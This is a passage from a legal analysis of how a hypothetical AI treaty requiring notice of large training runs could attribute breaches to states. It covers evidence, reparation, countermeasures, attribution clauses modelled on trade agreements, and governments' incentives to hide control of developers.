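Power records could help establish whether a firm carried out a huge training run, but they would contain nothing about whether officials ordered it. At the chip speeds assumed for India's offer to Sarvam, a run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 160,000 H100 chips for six months, and the chips alone would draw roughly 110 megawatts. A utility's records could reveal or rule out a load that large, but they could not distinguish one huge training run from several smaller ones or from a service answering customers' questions.

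Investigators may use AI to search large collections of leaked files. Chen and colleagues consider such tools useful, but note that the standard of proof stays the same and that an accuser must still justify each step from the data to the conclusion.

### Stolen evidence and action without a court

The best evidence of a secret order may have been stolen. International law has no general rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters without permission to collect mines as evidence, and the Court condemned the method but used the evidence. The Chinese and European teams in Chen and colleagues' working group agree that a court might do so again, but they disagree about what a state may do on its own.

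The Chinese team argues from the principle of good faith that a state should not base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, and that a response based on such an accusation should not count as lawful. The European team would hold the accuser responsible for stealing evidence, but argues that the theft does not make its response unlawful if the accusation is correct. Under the Chinese approach, a government could hide its orders so well that only a spy could find them, and then object to the spying. The European approach favours states with good intelligence services, but it is better suited to a secret training programme, where a stolen copy of the order may be the only evidence of it.

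The teams also differ over how sure a state must be before it takes countermeasures. The European team finds no fixed standard outside the courts, so a state acts at its own risk and may itself be in the wrong if its accusation is mistaken. The Chinese team thinks the state must first meet a threshold of evidence, though it doubts that anyone can define it clearly. The disagreement matters most when a state guesses correctly. If it takes countermeasures over B's run on little more than a hunch that proves right, only the Chinese team would object to the lack of evidence.

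Published government positions do not settle this. The Czech Republic wants "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Estonia a reasonable but not absolute one.

According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response needs stronger proof. A state that ends a voluntary research partnership with B's country breaks no obligation and needs no legal proof, but a state that withholds chips it must supply under a treaty needs substantial proof. The Court instead requires stronger proof for graver charges. The two standards can diverge, since a minor reporting breach might provoke a drastic response. Outside court, the severity of the response seems the better guide, because the response is what harms a state wrongly blamed.

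### A file on developer B

Suppose the complaining state has assembled the following file:

- Power records and a former engineer's training log both point to a run of about 1.4 × 10^27 operations.
- The share register lists the state's 1% stake and its director.
- According to leaked board minutes, B's managers proposed a run of 6 × 10^26 operations. The state's director then passed on the "expectations" of an unnamed department, and the board approved the larger run.
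- Nine days later, a regulator released 70,000 more chips to B.
- Several newspapers, all citing anonymous officials, reported that the government had ordered the run.

The file is enough as prima facie evidence on both points. If the government does not answer, the power records and the log establish the run, and the minutes and the chips establish direction. The government might rebut the case, for instance by producing the full minutes and showing that the department's expectations concerned data security.

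On a preponderance of evidence, the run is still proved unless the government can discredit the log. State direction is less certain. The managers wanted a smaller model and changed their plan at the meeting where the director spoke, which makes official pressure the more likely explanation. The chip release is consistent with pressure, but the regulator may simply have been granting B's request. The claim would probably succeed if the minutes are genuine and the government offers only a denial, but would probably fail if B had already promised a customer a model that needed the larger run. The newspaper reports add almost nothing because they may share one source.

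If the court requires fully conclusive proof, the complaining state might be able to prove that the run took place, provided independent experts can check the log against B's machines. It could not prove direction, because nobody has identified the department or shown that it expected a run of that size, and the director might have exaggerated the department's expectations to win the vote. The file, like the matching serial numbers, is highly suggestive but not conclusive. The complaining state would need something like a dated message in which an official asked for the larger run, preferably confirmed by the director under cross-examination.

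The Court might choose a standard between these last two, such as the high level of certainty it required for claims of failure to prevent genocide. The evidence of direction would probably fall short of that too.

### Treaty duties that would help

A treaty could require developers to record who proposed, changed and approved each large run, and to keep any messages with officials about it. Governments would keep their own copies of these messages. Inspectors could then compare the two sets, and any message that appeared in only one would need to be explained.

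Records help only if outsiders can see them. Serbia's objection about military secrets would be harder to sustain if the treaty let inspectors or judges read sensitive passages in private. The treaty could also build on the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. B's government would then have to name the department and say what it had asked for.

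If the government refused, the tribunal could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the missing evidence would have hurt the government's case. The Court's Statute provides for "formal note" of a refusal to produce documents, but that phrase doesn't specify the consequences. A treaty could specify them. In B's case, the tribunal could infer that the department had asked for the larger run. That inference would probably be enough on a preponderance of evidence and might satisfy a higher standard.

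A rival could invent an accusation, demand secret files and win when the government refused. The treaty should therefore require prima facie evidence from another source before a refusal can count against the government, and let the government rebut the inference. A duty to keep records also makes the inference fairer, because a missing document is much more suspicious if the state was obliged to keep it.

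Officials could still give their orders orally and record nothing. To learn of those orders, inspectors would need to interview B's managers and engineers without officials in the room, and the treaty would have to protect anyone who talked.

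## What follows once a treaty breach is attributed?

Suppose an official's message survives, and a tribunal finds that a minister ordered developer A to train a model with 2 × 10^27 operations. Nobody notified the inspectorate, so A's government has broken the invented treaty. It must stop the breach if it is still going on, and make reparation for the injury it has caused. The International Law Commission explains that the duty of reparation arises automatically, even if no other state demands it. The duty to notify also continues after the breach, so making reparation for one unnotified run does not permit another.

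### Can a state stop a run that has finished?

Article 30 requires a state to cease a wrongful act only while the act continues and the rule it breaks is still in force. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration illustrates the second condition. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand asked the tribunal to order them back to the island. The tribunal refused because France's duty to keep them there had ended when the three years ran out.

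If A's run is still under way, the government must halt it and give notice before resuming it. If the run is over, there may be nothing left to stop, even though the model still exists. Under Article 14, an act does not continue merely because its effects last, and the invented treaty does not restrict the model's use. A state that wants A's government to stop using the model or delete its weights would have to ask for restitution, which is reparation that restores the situation that existed before the wrongful act.

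Deleting the weights would literally restore that situation. Under Article 35, a state is excused from restitution only if it is materially impossible or imposes a burden out of all proportion to its benefit. Nobody could recall weights that A had already published, but deleting a private copy is easy, even if outsiders could never be sure it was the last one. Domestic law would not excuse a failure to make restitution, just as it does not excuse the breach itself.

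The better objection is that the treaty requires notice, not permission, so a government that had notified the inspectorate could have trained the model and kept it. The International Law Commission says that when a state breaks a procedural duty, restitution should not give the injured state more than it would have had if the duty had been performed. The Commission's example is *LaGrand*, in which the United States had failed to tell two arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice held that if this happened again and the detainee received a severe sentence, the United States would have to review the conviction and sentence, but it did not say that the conviction would be void.

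By analogy, A's government would have to give full notice late, including the training records, and grant inspectors whatever access they would have had at the time. It might also have to secure the weights and suspend use of the model during the inspection, since a late inspection of a model already in service is less useful than a timely one. Deleting the model would be the natural remedy if the treaty had banned such models outright.

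The other members could also ask for guarantees that the breach will not happen again, such as meters on A's chips or the repeal of a secrecy law that kept officials from giving notice. Article 30 requires guarantees only where circumstances call for them. In *LaGrand*, the Court accepted an American commitment to a compliance programme and left the choice of means to the United States. By contrast, in *Trail Smelter*, a case about fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, the tribunal specified how the smelter had to operate. A government that hid a run would have a weak claim to choose its own safeguards.

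### What is a lost safety margin worth?

If restitution does not fully repair the injury, the state owes compensation for damage that can be valued in money. For other injury, it owes satisfaction, such as an apology or a formal acknowledgement of the breach.

The other members have lost the chance to look at A's plans before training began. They may have cared about this most, but it has no market price. An analyst might estimate that the secret run raised the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in ten thousand, an expected loss of $100 million. A claim for that amount would probably fail, because compensation covers only damage a state has actually suffered. The Commission recognises that the harm from some breaches, such as fishing in a closed season, may be "distant, contingent or uncertain", so a state may be in breach without owing compensation.

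In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court said that a tribunal may exceptionally award a global sum, guided by fairness, when the exact extent of damage is uncertain. This helps a state whose damage is real but hard to measure much more than a state that was endangered but not harmed.

Expenses are easier to claim. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing it. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half the claim. A state that hurriedly tested its power grid against attacks by A's model could make a similar claim for the cost of the tests. It might not recover the cost of its officials' time, because the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected such a claim in the *Saiga* case. The tribunal considered dealing with the wrongful arrest of a ship to be part of a flag state's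 normal work.

Suppose instead that criminals steal the model and use it to attack foreign hospitals. The Court requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. A's government would argue that the model would have existed even if it had given notice. The claimant would have to show that notice would have made a difference, perhaps because inspectors would have found the weak security that let the thieves in. If it did, the thieves' part in the harm would not by itself reduce the award. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain won its full claim of £843,947 even though Albania had not laid the mines.

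International law generally does not allow punitive damages. If a secret run harmed nobody, A's government might owe little more than a late notice, repayment of a few expenses and an admission that it broke the treaty.

### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Notice is the main provision of the invented treaty, so a secret run at twice the threshold would very probably be a material breach, though filing a notice one day late might not be.

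With more than two parties, Article 60 offers these options:

- All the other parties, if unanimous, can suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty.

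The Commission describes the last option as a right to terminate or suspend, but the Convention's text lets a single party only suspend.

A breach does not by itself end a treaty. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice held that the treaty was still in force even though both sides had broken it.

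Suspension is usually a poor remedy for breach of an AI treaty, because it also frees the violator from its obligations to the suspending state. A government that wants to know about a rival's next training run therefore has more reason to keep the treaty in force, though one that regrets joining may welcome the rival's breach as an excuse to leave.

### The conditions for countermeasures

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. The injured state temporarily withholds something it owes the wrongdoer, to induce the wrongdoer to stop and make reparation. Under Articles 49 to 53, it must meet several conditions:

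- It must first demand that the wrongdoer comply. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets that the wrongdoer could withdraw.
- It may withhold only what it owes the wrongdoer, not what it owes other states.
- It must choose measures that it can reverse, as far as possible.
- The measures must be commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
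- It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights, or interfere with the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. It must also respect any dispute procedure that applies.
- It must stop once the wrongdoer has complied. It must also suspend the measures if the breach has ceased and a tribunal that can bind both sides is hearing the dispute.

Proportionality is the most disputed issue. In the *Air Service* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles in response. The tribunal thought that comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the dispute also involved a principle that was important given the United States' air agreements with many other countries. It found that the American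 response was not clearly disproportionate. Paul Reuter, one of the arbitrators, had serious doubts about that finding.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court also found Czechoslovakia's countermeasure disproportionate. Hungary had no legal excuse for abandoning its work on the dams, but Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. The Court did not decide whether the diversion also had to be reversible.

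*Air Service* would support a firm response to A's run, because one missing notice may do little measurable harm but still weakens confidence in every other notice that members file. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* limits that argument. If A's government shared a research data centre with the complaining state, the missing notice would not justify taking the whole centre.

The complaining state might prefer to respond with an unnotified run of its own, but it owes notice to all the treaty's members, so a secret run would also wrong those that had done nothing. The state could not reverse the measure either because, as the Commission points out, notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place. Countermeasures need not concern the same subject as the breach, though they are easier to defend as proportionate if they do.

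### Sorting the possible responses

A government can respond in many unfriendly ways without breaking any obligation. Lawyers call this retorsion. The table sorts four possible responses to A's run.

| Response | Duty it might break | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Ending chip sales that no treaty requires | None | Lawful unfriendly act |
| Suspending a treaty duty to share data on AI accidents | The duty to share | Countermeasure, lawful if it meets the conditions |
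| Raising tariffs above the maximum rates promised at the WTO | WTO commitments | Probably unlawful unless a security exception applies |
| Hacking the data centre to disrupt a training run | Possibly sovereignty or the ban on force | Unlawful if it amounts to force, otherwise doubtful |

A state that ends discretionary chip sales does not have to make a prior demand or show that its response is proportionate. This is less certain if the state bans private companies from exporting chips, because WTO rules restrict export bans and the state might have to rely on the WTO's security exception.

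Suspending the data-sharing duty is a good candidate for a countermeasure because the state can easily resume sharing. The state would still be wise to pass on urgent warnings, since withholding one could cause irreversible harm.

Tariffs are harder to justify. WTO members need authorisation before they retaliate, as China did in its $645 million dispute with the United States, and that procedure covers only breaches of WTO rules. A government could argue that general law lets it suspend a trade commitment over an AI breach, but a WTO panel might refuse to consider whether another treaty had been broken. The government could cite the bans that the European Community and several other governments placed on imports from Argentina in 1982, after Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands. Other trading states disputed the claim that the security exception covered those bans.

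Hacking raises the most problems. If the hack wrecked power equipment or endangered people, it could amount to force, which Article 50 forbids. Only pausing the run might qualify as a countermeasure, and the attacker could defend the lack of warning by arguing that notice would have let the target block the hack. Erasing the partly trained model would be hard to call reversible. If A had rented machines in a third country, the hack might also breach a duty to that country. Proportionality is doubtful too, because the treaty entitles other members to know about a run, not to prevent it.

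### Accusing the wrong state

Suppose a state withholds $2 billion worth of chips that it must supply under a treaty, because it believes B's government ordered B's run. A tribunal later finds that B acted alone. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril", so its honest belief is no defence. It has broken the supply treaty and owes reparation, and B's government may take countermeasures in return.

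The Commission rejects the view that a reasonable belief in a breach is enough to justify countermeasures. The *Air Service* tribunal's remark that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself might suggest otherwise, but the Commission notes that the tribunal had found France in breach.

A mistaken accuser could owe far more than a government that had secretly trained a model and harmed nobody. B's government could calculate its loss from the missing chips fairly easily, but nobody can put a monetary value on a missing notice. A state with weak evidence would do better to end only voluntary cooperation. If a tribunal has jurisdiction, the state could also ask it for provisional measures, such as an order to preserve B's training records.

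### Who may respond when no single state is injured?

A's secret run may leave every other member equally worse off. Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the wrongdoer owed it the duty individually or the breach specially affects it. Every other member also counts as injured if the breach radically changes their position with respect to further performance of the treaty. The Commission gives a disarmament treaty as an example.

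The hypothetical treaty might fit that description, because governments may be willing to reveal their large training runs only while their rivals do the same. But the Commission wants the category to stay narrow and warns that not every breach of such a treaty belongs in it. A deliberate secret training run by a leading AI power is much more likely to qualify than a small state's clerical mistake. If a breach qualifies, every member may take countermeasures.

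A member that does not qualify as an injured state can still bring a claim under Article 48 when the treaty protects a collective interest. It can demand that the breach stop and ask for guarantees that it will not happen again. It can also claim reparation for an injured state or for the others the duty protects, but not for itself. In the early *Wimbledon* case, Germany had wrongly kept a ship out of the Kiel Canal. France claimed damages because one of its nationals had borne the loss, while Japan, which had lost nothing, asked only for a declaration. The International Court of Justice took the same approach in its climate opinion, holding that any party to the climate treaties may invoke another's responsibility for breaking their main duties on emissions, but that a party without an injury cannot claim compensation for itself.

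Whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures is disputed. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but does not define the term. The Commission found some examples of such measures. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights without following the procedures in their air treaties. In 1998, in response to the crisis in Kosovo, Britain stopped Yugoslav flights immediately, although its agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. Britain justified this on "moral and political grounds", which is not the same as claiming a legal right. In 2001 the Commission concluded that the law was uncertain.

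Practice has grown since then. Western governments froze the Russian central bank's assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many lawyers now think customary international law allows collective countermeasures for breaches of duties owed to the whole international community, but governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia argued that uninjured states may use countermeasures to help the victim of a cyber operation, and France rejected the idea.

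Supporters argue that without collective countermeasures, a wrongdoer can ignore a duty that protects states generally but no state in particular. Critics fear that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers, and that several responses, each proportionate alone, could together be excessive. Even if the supporters are right, the invented treaty creates a duty only towards its members, so a rule about duties to the whole international community might not cover it. An uninjured member would take less legal risk by responding with unfriendly acts that break no obligation.

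### What remains if the run was not the state's

If the evidence does not connect B's run to its government, a claimant could not use Article 16 against that government for helping B. Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act, and B is a company with no treaty obligation to break. The article applies only if the assisting state knows the circumstances and intends to help, its help contributes significantly to the act, and the act would also be unlawful if that state committed it.

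Article 16 applies when one government helps another breach the treaty. Suppose A's government orders a secret training run, and a second member's government provides the data centre, knowing that nobody has notified the inspectorate and wanting to keep the run hidden. The second government is responsible for its own help, though it would not have to compensate for the run itself if A would clearly have trained the model anyway. A ruling against the second government might be difficult to get, because its responsibility depends on a breach by A's government, and the Court will not decide a case if it must first judge the conduct of an absent state that has not consented.

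A failure of due diligence is a more promising basis for a claim against B's government, because poor regulation is the state's own omission. In the climate opinion, the Court held that granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels can be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate. A state is responsible if it did not take all the measures in its power to prevent significant harm, not merely because harm occurs. The Court also agreed that, for pollution of the sea, riskier activities require more care. By analogy, a claimant could argue that B's government licensed a very large data centre without ever asking what B would train there.

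The analogy needs a primary rule, however. The Court relied on treaties and customary duties that protect the environment, and the invented treaty has no counterpart to these. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the right to life, read with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is irreversible. The argument is plausible as a reason for states to act, but its legal basis is less secure. The article notes that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content and that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. Governments have not agreed on a customary duty of due diligence even for hacking, a much more familiar danger.

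Even if a tribunal accepted such a duty, it would be a duty to regulate, not to report B's run. The tribunal could tell a government that had ignored its AI industry to adopt and enforce suitable rules.

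## What attribution rule could an AI treaty contain, and how would states adapt?

The invented treaty has no attribution rule, but its drafters could add one. Under Article 55 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), such a rule displaces the general ones only "where and to the extent that" it governs the same matter. A treaty can therefore replace the rules on attribution without changing those on reparation and countermeasures.

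In Bosnia's case, the International Court of Justice required special rules to be "clearly expressed". Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, looked for such rules in the laws of war, the law on the use of force and European human rights law. He found that they are rare and always controversial, and that on a strict reading of the Court's requirement there may be none. Drafters who want a special rule should therefore state it explicitly in the treaty.

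### Rules that narrow by accident

A special rule can widen or narrow the range of people whose conduct counts as the state's. Several trade agreements have narrowed the range, perhaps without their drafters intending to.

Article 1503 of NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, required each government to ensure that its state enterprises followed the rules on investment whenever they used governmental authority it had delegated to them. In *UPS v. Canada* (2007), an American courier company complained about the state-owned Canada Post. The tribunal held that NAFTA's provisions on state enterprises displaced the general rules in Articles 4 and 5. The tribunal in *Mesa Power v. Canada* (2016) took the same approach to an Ontario electricity agency.

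The tribunal in *Al Tamimi v. Oman* (2015) went further. The trade agreement between the United States and Oman covers a state enterprise when it exercises "regulatory, administrative, or other governmental authority". From this wording, the tribunal inferred that state control of an enterprise, the basis for attribution under Article 8, was no longer a ground for attribution. Milanovic objects that mentioning one ground does not logically exclude the others. He thinks the tribunal wrongly feared that Article 8 would make a state responsible for everything its companies did. The objection is sound, but drafters have to plan for tribunals that would reject it.

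The Korea–US agreement has a similar gap. It defines a party's "measures" as those of central, regional and local governments and authorities, and those of non-governmental bodies using delegated powers. The definition does not mention companies acting on a state's instructions, so Elliott could not rely on Article 8 to attribute the pension fund's vote to Korea.

An AI treaty that copied any of these clauses could be worse for a complaining state than a treaty with no attribution clause. If a minister ordered A to train a model, Article 8 would normally make the training the state's conduct. Under the NAFTA wording, the government could argue that A had used no delegated authority, since training a model is not like granting a licence or expropriating a factory. A sentence stating that the treaty's grounds for attribution apply in addition to the general rules would prevent this.

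### Attribution or a duty to ensure?

Article 22 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investment and trade, requires each state to "ensure" that its state enterprises sell goods and services consistently with the treaty's investment rules. It also forbids states from encouraging or requiring these enterprises to breach the treaty's other provisions. Grasso and Hunter, in *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*, call the article a fundamental rule of attribution, meant to stop governments from using their companies to get around the treaty. They also say it repeats the general rules of attribution, which cannot be quite right, because those rules do not make a state responsible for every sale by a company it owns.

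It is simpler to read Article 22 as the state's own promise about how its enterprises will behave. If an enterprise misbehaves, the state has broken that promise, whether or not the sale counts as state conduct. The hypothetical treaty could do the same by requiring each member to ensure that no developer it owns trains a model with more than 10^27 operations without giving notice.

The weakness of this approach is the word "ensure". In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state's duty to ensure that the mining companies it sponsors follow the rules was only a duty of due diligence. Drafters who want a stricter rule should add that reasonable care is no defence.

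### Which enterprises do trade agreements cover?

The Energy Charter Treaty does not define a state enterprise, so tribunals have to devise their own test. More recent agreements define the term in detail.

Chapter 17 of the trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) took its text from an earlier agreement, the TPP. The CPTPP's members suspended parts of the TPP, but according to Matsushita and Lim, in *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, this did not substantially affect Chapter 17. The text in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* covers an enterprise that is mainly engaged in commercial activities if the state meets any one of three tests:

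- It directly owns more than 50% of the shares.
- It controls more than 50% of the votes through ownership interests.
- It can appoint a majority of the board.

The fund holds A's shares, so A's government does not own A directly. A would probably still meet one of the other tests if the government can tell the fund how to vote. B and C would meet none of them.

USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, covers more enterprises than NAFTA did. It includes those the state owns indirectly and those it has the power to control through a minority stake, according to the text in the International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2023). A state has that power if its stake lets it "determine or direct important matters", such as major spending, beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. A proposed EU chapter, *State Owned Enterprises, Enterprises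 Granted Special Rights or Privileges and Monopolies*, refers instead to control over "strategic decisions". Both texts also include a version of the NAFTA rule on delegated authority.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US trade representative published *Public Enterprises and Designated Monopolies*, a model chapter for future negotiations. It is the broadest of these texts, though it is not a treaty. It covers enterprises that a government can control, even if the government owns no part of them. In a one-party state, "government" may include a party organisation, or party members whom it has placed in the enterprise. Regulatory authority does not count as control, and neither do the conditions of a government loan by themselves, so the test does not cover every company.

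B's party committee could therefore count as part of the government under the American model. The complaining state would still have to show that the committee or the state's director could determine, direct or initiate important matters, and one board seat does not show that.

The trade lawyer David Gantz, quoted in Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*, writes that many observers prefer USMCA's "bright-line rules" to the WTO's vague term "public body". USMCA's 50% tests fit that description, but its test for minority control requires a panel to weigh all the legal and factual elements of each case.

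### A research lab could escape

Trade negotiators wrote these definitions for companies that sell things. USMCA covers only enterprises mainly engaged in commercial activities, which it defines as those aimed at making a profit. A footnote excludes work done on a not-for-profit or cost-recovery basis. A public institute that trains frontier models and gives them to the army, or publishes them for free, would fall outside the definition even if the state owned all of it.

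Other provisions would widen the gap. USMCA exempts enterprises from some obligations if their commercial revenue is below a threshold, initially 175 million Special Drawing Rights, an IMF unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. A frontier lab could fall below that threshold while spending billions. The EU's agreement with New Zealand covers only the commercial part of an enterprise that also does non-commercial work, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *State-Owned Enterprises*. In the trans-Pacific text, several governments exempted enterprises owned by provinces or cities from many of the rules, which would matter for an institute like the Shanghai laboratory.

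These limits make sense in trade law, because a lab that sells nothing takes no customers from foreign competitors. A model's size does not depend on whether anyone sells it, so an AI treaty should define a developer as anyone who trains a model above the threshold, for whatever purpose.

### An ownership threshold

The simplest clause would make a member state responsible for every run above 10^27 operations by a developer it controls. Control would mean holding most of the developer's shares or votes, directly or through other bodies, or being able to appoint most of its board.

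The clause covers A but not B or C. The complaining state would need only a share register and proof of the run. A's government would be responsible even if A's managers had hidden the run from the fund. This rule is strict, but an owner can demand to know what its company is training.

A government could evade the clause by selling shares until it held 49%, while keeping an informal say over who runs the company. It could also divide its holding among several cities. The American model chapter addresses the second tactic by counting the combined control a government holds through several chains of ownership. Lowering the threshold would address the first. A 1% threshold would cover B, but it would also make a state whose fund had bought 1% of a foreign lab responsible for runs the state could not stop or observe.

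### A control test with a presumption

Another clause could make a member responsible if its officials decided that a run would take place or how large it would be. This is close to Article 8, but the treaty would presume that officials had made the decision if the state had any of these links to the developer:

- a majority of the shares, or a smaller stake with special rights
- a serving official or a ruling-party body in its management
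- a contract for the model, or public computing power for the run

The government could rebut the presumption with evidence that the company had decided for itself.

All three developers would trigger the presumption, for different reasons. To rebut it, A's government could produce the fund's papers and let A's managers testify. B's government would have to produce full board minutes and explain any message its director had delivered. C's government could produce the contract to show that the ministry had only bought access.

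The argument for shifting the burden is that the order is hard to find. *Reforming WTO Rules on State-Owned Enterprises* (Wu, 2019) notes the same difficulty in subsidy disputes. The main drawback is that a government with innocent but secret dealings, or poor records, could lose a case it deserved to win. The links in the list need to stay narrow. If an ordinary licence or safety inspection triggered the presumption, governments would have a reason not to regulate.

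Trade agreements offer a partial remedy when a state gives orders orally and the company's minutes omit them. Under annexes to the trans-Pacific agreement and USMCA, governments in certain disputes over state enterprises exchange written questions and have 30 days to answer. If a government does not cooperate, the panel hearing the dispute "should draw adverse inferences", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, but it must consider whether the questions were reasonable.

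Another safeguard could be modeled on the trans-Pacific agreement's annex on Singapore, which exempts companies owned by Singapore's sovereign funds from a rule on government assistance. A company generally loses the exemption if, in the previous five years, the state or the fund appointed its chief executive or most of its board, or actively directed its business decisions in ways the chapter forbids. A similar look-back period in an AI treaty would stop a ministry from avoiding attribution by giving up its board seat a month before a secret run.

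### A list of named developers

The members could instead list developers in an annex, and each member would be responsible for every large run that its own listed companies or their subsidiaries conduct. A would probably be on the list. B and C would be listed only if other states insisted and the companies' own governments agreed.

A government would seldom be surprised to be held responsible, because it would have accepted each developer on the list. But the list could go out of date. If the state sold a listed developer to private investors, it would remain responsible for that developer until the treaty's members removed it. Omissions are a bigger problem, because companies can become important faster than governments amend treaties. For example, few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before 2025.

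A government could also move a listed developer's engineers and chips into a new, unlisted company. To prevent this, the annex would have to cover any company that took over most of a listed developer's staff or computing power.

Trade negotiations give some idea of how governments would bargain over which developers an AI treaty lists. Malaysia obtained exemptions in the trans-Pacific agreement for two investment institutions, Permodalan Nasional Berhad and the pilgrims' fund Lembaga Tabung Haji. Mexico obtained one in USMCA for joint ventures between its state energy companies and private investors that meet certain conditions. In an AI treaty, each government would probably offer its weaker labs and try to keep its best one off the list.

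### All frontier training on a member's territory

The broadest clause would attribute every run above the threshold to the state on whose territory it took place. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent. It makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private companies carry them out, and requires them to authorise and supervise the private ones.

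The clause would cover A, B and C without anyone having to examine shares, party committees or contracts. It would be stricter than a duty of due diligence, because it would also make a government responsible for a run that B had skilfully concealed from it.

That strictness is easier to justify for a duty to give notice than for most other duties. A government can require data-centre operators to report such runs and can check their electricity use, so it can comply with little effort. If the treaty banned large runs altogether and allowed severe penalties, it would be much less fair to treat a deceived government as the wrongdoer. Drafters could require a state that breaches the treaty unknowingly only to give late notice and accept an inspection.

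Developers could avoid the clause by training in a country that had not joined the treaty, so the clause should also cover training runs abroad by companies based in a member state. A developer could also split one run among data centres in three countries, and the treaty would then have to count the whole run against each country.

Milanovic doubts that attribution should vary by subject, since it is hard to explain why terrorism should have a special rule when genocide does not. Danger alone would also be a poor reason for a special rule for AI. A better reason is that frontier training runs can happen in only a few places, and governments can find out where those places are.

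The table compares the four clauses.

| Clause | Developers covered | Likely false positive | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | A | A run that managers hid from the state | Selling shares but keeping influence |
| Control with a presumption | A, B and C, unless the government rebuts it | A government that cannot reveal innocent dealings | Oral orders |
| Named developers | Probably A | A company the state has since sold | An unlisted company |
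| All training on the territory | A, B and C | A run hidden from a careful regulator | Training in a non-member state |

The territorial clause seems best for the invented treaty, because the treaty's only duty is to give notice and the clause avoids most of the problems of proving state direction. Large AI powers might refuse to accept that much responsibility for private companies. The control test would then be the best fallback, because it is the only other clause that could cover all three developers without states having to agree on which ones to name.

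### When hiding control pays

If a treaty makes a government responsible for the runs of any developer it controls, the government may give up control, hide it, or keep it and accept the responsibility because it values control more. An example with invented numbers shows when each choice makes sense.

Suppose A's government values its power to direct A's training at $400 million a year. Each year, there is a 10% chance that it will order a run it does not want to report. The government will lose $2 billion, mainly through countermeasures, if a tribunal attributes the run to it. When the government controls A openly, a complaining state has a 50% chance of proving its case. The expected liability is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year.

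The government could instead pass its orders through informal intermediaries. Control would then be clumsier and worth only $350 million, but the chance of proof would fall to 10%. Or it could sell its shares and deal with A as an ordinary customer, which would leave the government with influence worth $150 million and no liability.

| Choice | Annual value | Expected liability | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
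| Control A openly | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Hide the control | $350 million | $20 million | $330 million |
| Give up control | $150 million | None | $150 million |

With these numbers, the government hides its control of A. Hiding is its best choice for any penalty between $1.25 billion and $20 billion, so a heavier penalty would make it give up control only if the penalty exceeded $20 billion.

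Better evidence has more effect. If a presumption and a duty to keep records raised the chance of proving hidden control to 45%, hiding control would be worth $260 million at the original penalty and would no longer be the best choice at any penalty. The government would control A openly if the penalty was below $5 billion and give up control if it was higher.

The easiest response, which the example leaves out, is to report the run. A government that controls A can tell it to send the notice, and then has no breach to hide. Governments that want secret runs therefore have the strongest incentive to conceal control, and fewer would want them if the treaty protected the commercial and military details in a notice.

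The four clauses also create different incentives. Under an ownership threshold, a government can escape liability by selling a few shares. Under the territorial clause, giving up or hiding control does not reduce its liability, and some control over developers becomes useful because it helps the government prevent breaches. A government might use preventing breaches as an excuse to take over private labs, although a law requiring them to report large runs would usually be enough.

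### Do governments organise companies around liability?

There is little evidence that states choose corporate structures to avoid responsibility. *Attribution in International Law* raises concerns about outsourcing, but it also describes an opposite trend, in which power has become more centralised in state-owned enterprises. That trend would be surprising if fear of liability strongly influenced states. Outsourcing also has other plausible causes, such as saving money.

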